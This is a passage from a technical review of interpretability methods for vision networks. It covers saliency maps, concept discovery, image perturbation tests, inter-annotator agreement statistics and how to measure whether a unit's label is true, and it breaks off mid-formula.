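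Researchers also cannot check a map simply by seeing whether it marks the right object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a network may rely on the surroundings, in which case an accurate map will overlap poorly with the object. If a network recognises sharks from the sea around them, a map that highlights the shark looks better but is a less accurate explanation of what the network used. Agreement between maps is also limited evidence. Hinns and Martens found that six methods largely agreed on pictures of Chihuahuas, but methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake.

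Different maps can also explain different things about the same prediction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classifies maps partly by what they compare the prediction with, and warns that users may misunderstand what a map explains. A map of why a network predicted "ambulance" might highlight the wheels, while a map of why it predicted "ambulance" rather than "van" might highlight the stripe. Annotators who see only the first map could label it correctly and still leave out the stripe.

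### Using several maps for each image

One remedy is to look for more than one explanation of the same prediction. Rathore and Tadepalli search for small sets of regions that are sufficient by themselves, meaning that the network's score stays above 90% of the original when the rest of the image is blurred. They also check that no smaller selection from the set is sufficient. An image can have several such sets, and they show three for one photograph of a bee-eater, a kind of bird.

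This helps when an image contains more evidence than the network needs to classify it. An ambulance might be recognisable from its stripe and wheels or from its siren and windows, and a single map could highlight only one of these combinations. However, because of the 90% cut-off, a concept that makes only a small difference may still not appear in any set.

To find evidence from absence, Hesse and colleagues make maps for a category using images from other categories. In the ambulance example, they would map the score for "van" on a photograph of an ambulance. If the stripe counts against "van", it should have a negative value. Researchers need to keep the sign, because evidence for and against "van" would look the same on a map that shows only the size of each value.

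The researchers demonstrated the benefit with pictures of skin lesions. In their training images, every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. An existing correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". But when they put patches beside malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% of those lesions correctly, apparently because it had learned that a patch was evidence against "malignant". Correcting for this as well raised the figure to 43%. A network trained without the bias classified 77% of malignant lesions without patches correctly, so some of the reliance on patches probably remained.

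In the skin experiment, the extra maps roughly doubled the computation required, and the amount grows with the number of categories. Annotators would also have more to label.

Another approach is to design the network to make a separate map for each concept. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers that score a list of named concepts and then use those scores to choose a category. They found that earlier models often highlighted irrelevant regions, for example when asked to locate a horn. Their own concept maps overlapped with outlines drawn by people by only about 16% on average, compared with 17% for one earlier model, but did better on several other measures. Like a fixed dictionary, the method can't reveal a concept that isn't on its list.

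### Separating "what" from "where"

CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut and shovel example, finds its concepts before it locates them in an image. Fel and colleagues take many crops from images that the network assigned to one category, including its mistakes. They put the activations in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit, and approximate it with two smaller tables:

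A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W describes one concept as a pattern of activity across the units. Each row of U shows how much of every concept a crop contains. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so each crop is a sum of concepts, such as some "dirt" plus some "ski pants". CRAFT averages a crop's activations over all positions, so grass can count as the same concept whether it is at the top or bottom of a picture.

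To measure importance, the researchers randomly weaken the concepts in different combinations and record how the network's output Y changes. The importance of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all other concepts fixed)] / Var(Y)

The score for concept i is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when only that concept can change. It includes the concept's effects in combination with others. The score doesn't depend on how bright a region looks on a map, so a concept can rank highly even if it covers a large area faintly. CRAFT computes the scores before it maps where each concept occurs.

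Fel and colleagues tested whether this helped people predict a network's answers to new images. In these results, 1 is the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Fossil leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

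CRAFT helped most with the huskies and wolves task, which tested whether people could spot a biased network. The improvement for leaves was small, and none of the methods helped with foxes. Knowing what a network responds to evidently isn't always enough to predict what it will do.

If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can divide it into narrower ones using an earlier layer. The researchers showed people five crops and asked them to find the one that belonged to a different concept. For people without a background in machine learning, accuracy rose from 61% with the original concepts to 67% with the narrower ones. For experts it rose from 70% to 75%, which could have been due to chance. Narrower concepts may therefore be a little easier to name, but the researchers didn't ask either group to name them.

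CRAFT can also miss evidence. Its crops can remove the layout of the whole picture, and it looks for what the images contain, so it won't easily find evidence that comes from something being absent. Grobrügge and colleagues add that it doesn't measure *completeness*, or how much of the prediction the concepts account for. Their method calculates the part of the network's score that comes from none of its concepts. In one of their examples, completeness was 0.66, so about a third of the evidence remained unexplained. Researchers can tell from such a figure that something is missing, but not what it is.

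### Changing the image and measuring the effect

Researchers can test a suspected concept most directly by changing it in the images. For example, they could remove the stripes from ambulances, add them to plain vans and see how often the network's answer changes. This test could reveal that stripes mattered even if the maps had highlighted only 20 of the 120 ambulance stripes, in which case V in the table would be 0.

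It also works for concepts that have no place of their own. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, altered 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. They cut images into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed them to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Shuffling a grid of nine squares disrupts the overall shape, while 36 squares also break up the parts. These are the shares of their original accuracy that a standard network, a newer one and people kept:

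| What the researchers disrupted | ResNet50 | ConvNeXtV2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the parts | 28% | 65% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | – | – |
| Overall shape | 83% | – | – |

The researchers concluded that the standard network relied mainly on the shape of parts, contrary to an influential claim that such networks favour texture.

The comparison between shape and texture is slightly uneven. The researchers measured that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from shuffling being the stronger change. Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares, which could cause errors unrelated to the missing shape.

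Removing a concept can have no effect even when the network uses it. If either the siren or the stripe is enough for the network to answer "ambulance", removing only one may change nothing. Researchers should therefore remove concepts together as well as separately. They also need control edits, like Hesse and colleagues' random patches. For example, painting over a similar area of plain bodywork would show how much of the effect comes from the painting itself.

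Someone still has to suspect the concept before testing it. CRAFT, extra maps and a collection of the network's mistakes can help find candidates, but they may all miss the important concept.

### Asking annotators to compare altered images

Annotators could also suggest candidates if, instead of a highlighted region, they saw a change to the image that altered the network's answer. They might see two versions of the same van, learn that the network labelled one "van" and the other "ambulance", and describe the difference. This could help with colour and texture, which a saliency map can't separate from the object they belong to. It could also reveal when the network relies on the absence of something, such as a stripe, because the stripe missing from one picture would be visible in the other.

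None of these studies tested that task with people. Burgert and colleagues came closest, with 20 participants who saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and then named the object in it. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, and the study compared people's accuracy with the network's but didn't collect descriptions of the changes. Gu and colleagues compared versions of the same image, but they used an AI model instead of annotators, and the benefit was small.

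A fair test would mix image pairs in which the edit changed the network's answer with similar pairs in which it didn't, without telling annotators which were which. Annotators would describe every difference they saw, and researchers would then check which descriptions occurred mainly with changed answers. Otherwise, annotators might name the most obvious edit and assume it was the cause. For instance, if removing a stripe from a vehicle also left a smear on the paintwork, either the missing stripe or the smear could explain the changed answer. To tell which, researchers would need to add the same smear to a vehicle that kept its stripe.

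## Measuring whether annotators agree

Two people who look at the same hundred highlighted regions may name different ones, sort them into different groups, or use different words for the same group. Either of them might also give other answers next month. A study can do well on one of these points and badly on another, so each needs its own measure:

| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
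| Do annotators name the same regions? | Jaccard index | What they call them |
| Do they group the regions alike? | Cluster matching | The groups' names, and how much matching would occur by chance |
| Do they use the same words? | Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for short labels, text similarity for sentences | Synonyms (kappa and alpha), small but important differences (text similarity) |
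| Do they repeat themselves later? | Any of the above, applied to one person's answers on two occasions | Mistakes the person makes both times |

### Naming and grouping the same regions

The Jaccard index divides the number of regions that both annotators named by the number that at least one of them named:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one person names 70 of the 100 regions and another names 75, with 65 in common, they have named 80 regions between them. The index is then 65/80, or 0.81. Regions that neither person named don't count. The index doesn't correct for chance agreement, which matters when people name most of what they see. Two annotators who each named 70 regions at random would have about 49 in common and name about 91 between them, for an index of about 0.54.

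Cluster matching compares two annotators' groups and ignores the groups' names. Software pairs one annotator's groups one-to-one with the other's so that the pairs share as many regions as possible, then divides the number of shared regions by the number that both annotators named. Suppose one annotator sorts 100 regions on birds into 60 wings and 40 heads, and the other makes the same group of heads but splits the wings into 35 open and 25 closed. One-to-one matching pairs the wings with the open wings and the heads with the heads, which covers 75 regions and gives a score of 0.75. If one group may match several, the score rises to 1, because the annotators differed only in how finely they divided the wings.

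A high score is easy to get when one group is very large. If two people each randomly put 90 regions in one group and 10 in another, one-to-one matching would still give a score of about 0.82.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people's labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose annotators A and B look at 100 regions, and researchers record whether each person wrote "grass":

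| | B: "grass" | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "grass" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: something else | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 regions, so their raw agreement p_o is 0.80. But each uses "grass" for 30% of the regions. If they did so at random, both would write it for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of regions and neither would for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

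κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

In the 60 regions in the bottom row, A may have written "tree" where B wrote "car", and this table counts that as agreement because neither wrote "grass". Treating every name as its own category would fix this, but then "grass" and "lawn" would count as complete disagreement unless researchers had merged them first. Kappa for open naming therefore depends on how researchers merge names as well as on the annotators.

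Kappa also drops sharply when a label is rare. If both people wrote "grass" for only 2 regions, each wrote it alone for another 10, and neither wrote it for the remaining 78, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.05. *CAVE* (2025), a study of odd things in photographs, had three people rate each oddity and met this problem because most ratings fell at one end of the scale. It therefore added Gwet's AC2, a measure whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each answer is. For ratings of complexity, AC2 was 0.76, much higher than the standard measures.

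Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For the grass example, alpha is about 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Cohen's kappa compares two people who have both labelled everything, while alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing answers. Alpha can also count "grass" against "plant" as a smaller disagreement than "grass" against "car", provided researchers decide how much smaller. If annotators in a naming study leave the hardest regions blank, however, alpha covers only the easier ones, so it should appear alongside the Jaccard index.

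Correcting for chance can change which task seems more reliable. For *RealityBench* (2026), people judged whether images adequately documented pieces of physical work. They agreed 88% of the time in a task about rail attachments and 78% of the time in a task about wires, but alpha was slightly lower for the rail attachments (0.53) than for the wires (0.56).

Raw percentages are hard to interpret without this correction. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) asked 477 crowd workers to select the images that a phrase described, and reported 69.83% agreement between pairs of workers. But on average, workers selected fewer than a quarter of the images. If the researchers counted agreement image by image, two people who each picked a random quarter would have agreed on 62.5% of the images.

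*SAGE* (2026), a collection of labelled endoscopy images, cites Krippendorff's conventional minimum alpha of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions. Its annotators' agreement met this minimum for counting polyps (0.757) and spotting instruments (0.694), but not for identifying anatomical landmarks (0.512). The cut-off is useful as a warning, but researchers can't tell from it whether the landmarks are hard to see or the annotators were careless.

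### Scores for sentences

Two annotators rarely write the same sentence, so researchers compare the sentences' embeddings, often with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Synonyms score high, but so can "short grass" and "long grass", even though these labels would lead to different predictions about a network.

Similarity scores aren't on the same scale as kappa or alpha. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) uses both alpha and a similarity score for descriptions of videos of children. Alpha for the fixed labels ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the average similarity of the free descriptions was 0.66. The two figures of 0.66 aren't equivalent, because only alpha corrects for chance.

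A similarity score needs a comparison with descriptions of different things. The user study for *ConEx*, which compared three automatic methods, provides one:

| Method that found the concepts | Similarity for the same concept | Similarity for different concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| MCD | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| ConEx | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

MCD's score of 0.47 in the first column is nearly as good as ConEx's, but most of it could come from everyone writing about the same kind of picture, because people's descriptions of different MCD concepts were also alike. The MILANNOTATIONS scores of 0.17 to 0.27 would be easier to judge with a similar baseline for descriptions of different units.

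### The interactive naming study

*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) measured several of these kinds of agreement on the same regions. Five people sorted and named activation maps from a network that recognises birds.

For each of 12 species, the researchers first trained a small additional network that condensed 4,096 units into five, with almost no change in accuracy. For every photograph, they then kept the smallest set of these units that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species. This left 1,502 maps from 691 photographs, or about two per photograph.

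Annotators saw all the maps for one species on a single screen, without knowing which unit produced each map. They could create, name, and merge groups, move maps between them, or leave maps out. The researchers gave them no list of names and asked them only to avoid groups that applied to just one or two images. Some annotators made such groups anyway, and the researchers removed any group with fewer than three maps.

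In most categories, annotators left about 20–40% of the maps unnamed, and they largely left out the same ones. The most common result was that all five people named a map, and the next most common was that nobody did. Some unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background. Others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group. The rule against small groups probably raised this agreement, because it kept out rare features that only some people might have noticed.

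The researchers then compared every pair of annotators:

| Measure | Average | Lowest species average | Highest species average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in which maps they named (Jaccard) | 0.79 | 0.70 (black tern) | 0.86 (green jay) |
| Groups matched one to one | 0.78 | 0.69 (mallard, common tern) | 0.96 (red-winged blackbird) |
| Groups matched, with one allowed to match several | 0.91 | 0.85 (common tern, elegant tern) | 0.98 (red-winged blackbird) |
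| Equivalent names for one-to-one matches | 57% | 30% (green-tailed towhee) | 98% (red-winged blackbird) |
| Equivalent or nested names for one-to-one matches | 98% | 88% (black-capped vireo) | 100% (several species) |

The overlap of 0.79 is well above chance. Annotators who each named a random 60–80% of the maps would have had an overlap between 0.43 and 0.67. The matching scores are harder to assess, because chance agreement depends on the sizes of the groups, and some were large. For one annotator, the name "eye" alone explained 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs.

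Groups that share more maps count for more in the percentages for names. "Beak" and "nose" counted as equivalent, while "wing" and "open wing" counted as nested, meaning one name covers part of what the other covers.

These results suggest that the annotators differed more in how finely they grouped the maps than in what they saw. Letting one group match several raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91. This recovered more than half of the maps that one-to-one matching had missed, because one annotator had split a group that the other had kept whole. Matched groups also rarely had names like "tail" and "wing", which would have been common if the annotators had been looking at different parts of the bird.

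However, the 98% overstates how well people agreed about what was highlighted. The researchers counted "wing" and "wing and eye" as nested, although only one person had included the eye. They also report an "eye" group that matched another person's "head and wing", possibly because one annotator named only the brightest spot and the other included the fainter area around it. A finer vocabulary wouldn't remove that difference in how people read a map. A broad name such as "body" also contains nearly every other name for part of a bird. The percentage also leaves out maps that didn't fit the matching, and people were most likely to have seen different things in those maps.

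Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of overall agreement. Of the maps that at least one of two annotators named, about 35% (0.79 × 0.78 × 0.57) ended up in matching groups with equivalent names. Accepting nested names raises this to about 60%. An explanation that needs only "wing" could therefore use many more of these labels than one that depends on whether the wing is open or closed.

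Five annotators form ten pairs, and each person is in four of them, so one person with unusual habits affects 40% of the comparisons. For Brewer's blackbird, the share of equivalent names ranged from 0% for one pair to 100% for another. Five people are too few to show which result is typical, or whether a sixth would agree with the majority. Birds also make agreement easier, because their main parts have familiar names. Nobody sorted the maps a second time, so the study can't separate differences between people from changes in one person's choices.

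Asking people to form groups may itself have made their answers more alike. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) had 20 people explore 100 images on a large touch table while writing down the concepts they noticed. People could move the images into piles but rarely arranged them in meaningful groups. Annotators who don't sort regions unless asked might not use the distinctions that a sorting task brings out.

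### The same annotator six months later

In the ADE20K repeat test described earlier, the expert labelled 17.6% of pixels differently the second time. Zhou and colleagues divided these by cause, and did the same for the better of two outside annotators, who labelled 20 images:

| Reason a pixel differed from the expert's first labels | Expert, six months later | Better outside annotator |
|---|---|---|
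| Different outline | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Different name | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| Object labelled only once | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| Total | 17.6% | 58.5% |

Most of the outside annotators' differences from the expert came from regions they did not label. The two outside annotators marked an average of 16 regions per image, compared with the expert's 29. Excluding pixels that only one person labelled, the names differed on about 23% of the rest, compared with 6% when the expert repeated the labelling.

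Measuring by pixels gives large regions far more weight than small ones. In one image, the expert relabeled a broad area from "snow" to "ground". A few changes like this account for most of the 6.0%, and in the median image only 0.3% of pixels had a different name.

The other outside annotator, who had experience labelling images, agreed with the expert on 25% of pixels. Zhou and colleagues found that giving every image the same fixed layout of sky, wall, building and floor would get 20.9% of pixels right, so by this measure the annotator hardly did better than a template that ignored the picture. The low score reflects the measure's sensitivity to missing objects more than the annotator's ability to see what was in the images.

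The comparison is also uneven because the expert was compared with their own earlier work, while the outside annotators were compared with someone else's. The outside annotators might have been just as consistent with themselves. The expert also had the notebooks of names, which help one person stay consistent but don't make the names correct.

### How the choice of labels affects agreement

Agreement depends on the names offered as well as on the annotators. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (Diao and Giunchiglia, 2026) compared three ways of labelling pictures of birds, vehicles and musical instruments. Alpha was 0.912 with a plain list of names, 0.937 when the names were in a hierarchy, and 0.974 when the hierarchy also described what to look for, such as the crimson face and yellow-and-black wings of a goldfinch. Workers took about a third longer with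 the descriptions than with the plain list. Doubling the task from 50 to 100 images lowered alpha for all three methods.

These figures are probably much higher than open naming would reach, since each picture showed one clear object from 12 known categories. But they suggest a way to reduce differences in granularity. Diao and Giunchiglia point to a picture that appears in ImageNet under "musical instrument", "guitar" and "acoustic guitar". All three labels are right, and annotators can choose the same one only if someone tells them how specific to be.

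People can also agree on whether an explanation is good but disagree about its content. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators assessed explanations of 40 units in language models. They agreed on whether the explanation was plausible in 92.5% of cases (kappa 0.83), but on how to label the relationship between its parts in only 70% (kappa 0.58).

Specific names can lower agreement even among experts. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, generated synthetic images from the activations of networks that classify tissue, then asked four pathologists to label them. These are their results by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people:

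| Cancers the network had learned | Related cancers under one name | A separate name for each cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Eleven | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The pathologists agreed less when the network had learned more cancers, and also when they used finer names. With five cancers, using the finer names mainly meant telling colon cancer from rectal cancer, which look much alike under a microscope. Agreement on photographs of real tissue was also lower when the cancers resembled each other, and Gustav and colleagues concluded that the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the tissue itself. That seems right for colon and rectal cancer, but part of the disagreement must come from the synthetic images. In a separate test with nine kinds of bowel tissue, kappa was 0.75 for photographs but 0.31 for images that the researchers had generated to represent each kind.

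### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement is noise, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box or two people use different words for the same thing. In the user evaluation for *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), for example, one participant rejected the label "curvy" for a set of images and proposed "sinusoidal". Merging such answers or taking the majority label loses little information.

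Other disagreement comes from *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes them as common. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) includes one unit for mountains and highways and another for dining rooms and fire escapes. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* describes one that responds to both apples and sport. If one annotator labels that unit "apples" and another labels it "sport", both are partly right.

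Researchers can often tell the two cases apart if annotators label each image separately. Suppose ten people label ten top-activating images for each of two units:

| Unit | Answers for five of the images | Answers for the other five | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to apples and sport | 50 "apple" | 50 "sport" | 50 "apple", 50 "sport" |
| Responds to grass | 25 "grass", 25 "lawn" | 25 "grass", 25 "lawn" | 50 "grass", 50 "lawn" |

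The last column has the same pattern for both units. For the apple and sport unit, though, people agreed perfectly on every image, and the names changed only because the images did. For the grass unit, people disagreed about each image, and merging the two words would remove that disagreement.

Averaging the answers removes this difference. A majority vote over all of them would name the first unit either "apple" or "sport" and leave half of its behaviour unexplained. Averaging the embeddings of the two words would be worse, because the word nearest to the result might describe neither apples nor sport. The same information is lost earlier if annotators write only one description for a whole set of images.

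Even yes/no answers can lose information this way. Benou and Riklin Raviv showed each of their 32 participants three images at a time and asked whether the highlighted region was a valid part of a named concept, such as a wing for "bird". They averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 could mean that the region was unclear in all three images. It could also mean that the region was clearly right in two images and wrong in the third, and participants disagreed about whether two out of three was enough for a yes.

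Annotators may also disagree about a single image because the map covers two objects, or because the picture lacks the detail needed to choose between the available names, as with the pathologists. Asking the same people again helps distinguish these cases from noise. If each person gives the same answer as before, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and researchers should find out what each of them was looking at.

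The interactive naming study suggests that units with more than one name are common. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues checked how often annotators put maps from one unit in the same group. On average, only a little over half of an annotator's named maps were in the most common group for their unit, ranging from 37% for common terns to 77% for red-winged blackbirds. Some of this is due to how finely annotators divide parts, since a person who separates open from closed wings will split a wing unit in two. Still, giving each unit only its most common name would have mislabelled nearly half of the named maps by the annotators' own judgment.

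Several automatic methods now keep more than one label. *Compositional Explanations* joins concepts with "or", as in "greenhouse or vegetable garden". *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) keeps several candidate labels for a unit, but if their similarity exceeds 0.81, it treats them as repeats and keeps only the best. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which deals with language models, sorts the examples that activate a unit into clusters and then labels each cluster. For comparison, a person also labelled the clusters and rated how varied the unit was. Human annotators could likewise sort images into clusters before naming anything.

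How many labels a unit needs is partly a matter of judgment. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one unit that responds to donuts and carrots, which few people would group under anything more specific than "food". Another responds to "airplane" and "airport", which could be two concepts or one, "aviation". The choice affects what else a reader would expect the unit to respond to, because "aviation" also covers a pilot's uniform, which the two narrower labels don't.

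## Checking whether a label is true of the network

A label implies which other images will activate the unit and which won't. Researchers can test this prediction on images that weren't used to choose the label. However, most studies have looked only at the images that activate the unit most strongly, and a wrong label can seem to everyone to fit those images perfectly.

### What the top-activating images leave out

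In the earlier example, a unit responds only to convertibles, but annotators all label it "car". Researchers run 10,000 photographs through the network, and a second group checks whether "car" fits the images that activate the unit most. These all show convertibles, so everyone in the group says yes. Neither group has seen the photographs of 900 other cars, which do not activate the unit.

Here are four possible labels for this unit, which is active on the 100 convertibles and on nothing else:

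| Label | Images that show it | Share of active images that show it | Share of images showing it that activate the unit | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "convertible" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "car" | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.30 |
| "red convertible" | 20 | 20% | 100% | 99.2% | 0.45 |
| "zebra" | 50 | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | −0.01 |

Asking whether a label fits the top-activating images measures only the share of those images that show the concept, so if they all show convertibles, "car" scores as well as "convertible". The crowd workers who checked Network Dissection's labels answered this kind of question. *CoSy* (2024), which introduces an automatic way to evaluate labels, warns that the usual set-up for human studies can be misleading.

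A label can also fail in the opposite way, when the unit responds to the concept and to many other things. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes a unit labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road. The unit was active on 95.5% of pictures of central reservations found through Google Images, but also on 85% of pictures without one. If 1% of images showed a central reservation, only about 1.1% of the images that activated the unit would show one.

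Counting only responses above 60% of the unit's maximum activation reduced the false alarms to 2.9%, although a higher cut-off will also miss some central reservations. Requiring several units to be active at once also reduced false alarms. One "skyscraper" unit was active on 99.4% of skyscrapers and 55% of other pictures, while three such units were all active on 95.4% of skyscrapers and 29% of other pictures.

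These rates depend on the pictures used. At a cut-off of 40%, the "crosswalk" unit responded to 1.5% of the Google pictures without a crosswalk but to 9.8% of such pictures in ADE20K. To know how often a label will be wrong, researchers therefore need test images like the ones the network will process in use.

Top-activating images also leave out a unit's weaker responses. If the convertible unit responded at half strength to open boats, no boat would appear among its top images. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labelling units from their extreme activations misses this kind of information.

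### Which measures notice a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Researchers need two numbers for every image, the unit's activation and a score for whether the image shows the concept. The score can come from workers, an existing dataset or a model. Each evaluation method compares the two sets of numbers in a different way, so researchers can test the methods against one another.

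The framework includes two sanity checks. Both start with a label that fits the unit and then damage it:

- In the missing labels test, the researchers randomly delete half of the concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they add the concept to as many randomly chosen images as already had it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A useful measure should give the damaged label a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, and passed a measure if this happened for over 90% of units in both tests. They used real units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only five of 18 measures passed. These are some of the results for real units:

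| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Share of images showing the concept that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation, on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

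Oikarinen and colleagues call the measure in the first row "recall" and the one in the second "precision", while *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* swaps the names. A high recall in one paper can therefore correspond to a high precision in the other.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, the extra labels test adds 10 wrong labels, and accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%. The drop is small because the thousands of images that neither show the concept nor activate the unit still count as correct. For the same reason, "zebra" has higher accuracy than "car" in the convertible example.

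Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 in the same test. When the concept and the unit's responses are both rare, and both are simply present or absent, it is close to

√(share of active images that show the concept × share of images showing the concept that activate the unit)

A low value for either share pulls the result down. For "car" this gives √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32, close to the exact 0.30.

A good measure can still mislead if it is computed on the wrong images. Some studies save money by using a mixture of top-activating and random images. In a sample with 25 of each, the convertible unit would be active on all the top images, and the label "car" would fit them all. Only two or three of the random images would show a car without activating the unit, so the correlation would be about 0.9, three times its real value. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found this problem in language models in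 *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where they tested whether neurons responded to "all and only" the text that their labels described. Labels with very high correlations on such mixed samples often did much worse on this test.

Evaluations with generated images have a different weakness. To test the label "convertible", researchers can generate images of convertibles and check that the unit responds more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs. But some of those photographs will also contain unmarked convertibles. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that measures less affected by such omissions also tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

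Besides correlation and IoU, the measures that passed were cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. A measure can pass and still have flaws. Cosine similarity, for instance, changes if the same amount is added to all of a unit's activations, although the pattern of its responses stays the same. The researchers therefore also ranked the measures on units with a known meaning, mainly those in a classifier's last layer, where each unit stands for one category. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outscored every incorrect one, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the top-activating images alone 0.67. Correlation probably beat IoU because it uses the strength of each response, while IoU needs a threshold. Units in earlier layers may behave differently, and nobody knows their correct labels.

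None of these measures can show whether a unit affects the network's prediction, since a label could correlate perfectly with a unit that has no effect. Researchers still need to change the unit or the image and check whether the prediction changes.

### Estimating a correlation from 180 images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, ran the first crowd study to measure the correlation between labels and units:

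ρ = (1/N) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here N is the number of images, a_i is the unit's activation on image i, and c_i is the probability that image i shows the concept. Each μ is an average and each σ is a standard deviation. The correlation is high if the unit tends to be more active than usual on images that show the concept and less active on the rest.

The formula requires a rating for every image. With 50,000 images, three workers per image and $0.004 per rating, checking one label for one unit would cost about $600. Rating a random sample costs less, but the sample may contain almost no examples of the concept. If 1% of images show the concept, a random sample of 180 images will include fewer than two examples on average, and about one such sample in six will include none.

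The researchers used *importance sampling*, which deliberately picks informative images and then corrects for having done so. The best images to pick are those that contribute most to the correlation, but finding them would require knowing which images show the concept. The researchers got rough estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They used these to choose most of the sample and left 20% to chance:

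q(i) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2/N

Here q(i) is the probability of picking image i on each draw. An image ten times as likely to be picked as it would be if all images were equally likely counts a tenth as much in the calculation. Mixed samples of top-activating and random images give biased results because they lack this correction.

SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In one test, SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly for about half of the ResNet-50 units, and for those units importance sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was still about 27%. Choosing images by the unit's activation alone also did much better than random sampling. The published study's overall estimate is that importance sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

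### How much to trust a "yes"

Workers also make mistakes. The researchers tested them on 10 units, with 600 images per unit and nine workers per image, and compared their answers with ImageNet's categories. The reported error rate was 13% in an early draft from 2025 and about 23% in the published version.

Either rate causes serious trouble for rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a ground beetle and a worker with a 13% error rate looks at all of them. The worker will say yes to 87 of the 100 beetles, but also to 1,287 of the other 9,900 images, so only about 6% of the yeses will be right. More workers help, provided they all agree:

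| Answers for one image | Chance that the concept is there, with 13% errors | With 23% errors |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" out of one | 6% | 3% |
| Two out of two | 31% | 10% |
| Three out of three | 75% | 27% |
| Four out of four | 95% | 56% |

A majority vote doesn't account for how rare the concept is. With three workers and 23% errors, the majority would say yes to about 87 of the beetles and 1,330 of the other images. Even a label that described the unit exactly would then get a correlation of about 0.21 instead of 1. The real effect is probably smaller, because few people would mistake a church for a beetle, and SigLIP had helped select most of the test images as informative. Still, a low correlation can come from errors in the ratings as well as from a wrong label.

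*Bayesian pooling* starts with the probability that an image shows the concept, called the *prior*, and updates it with each answer. If workers make mistakes at rate e, and y of them say yes and n say no, then

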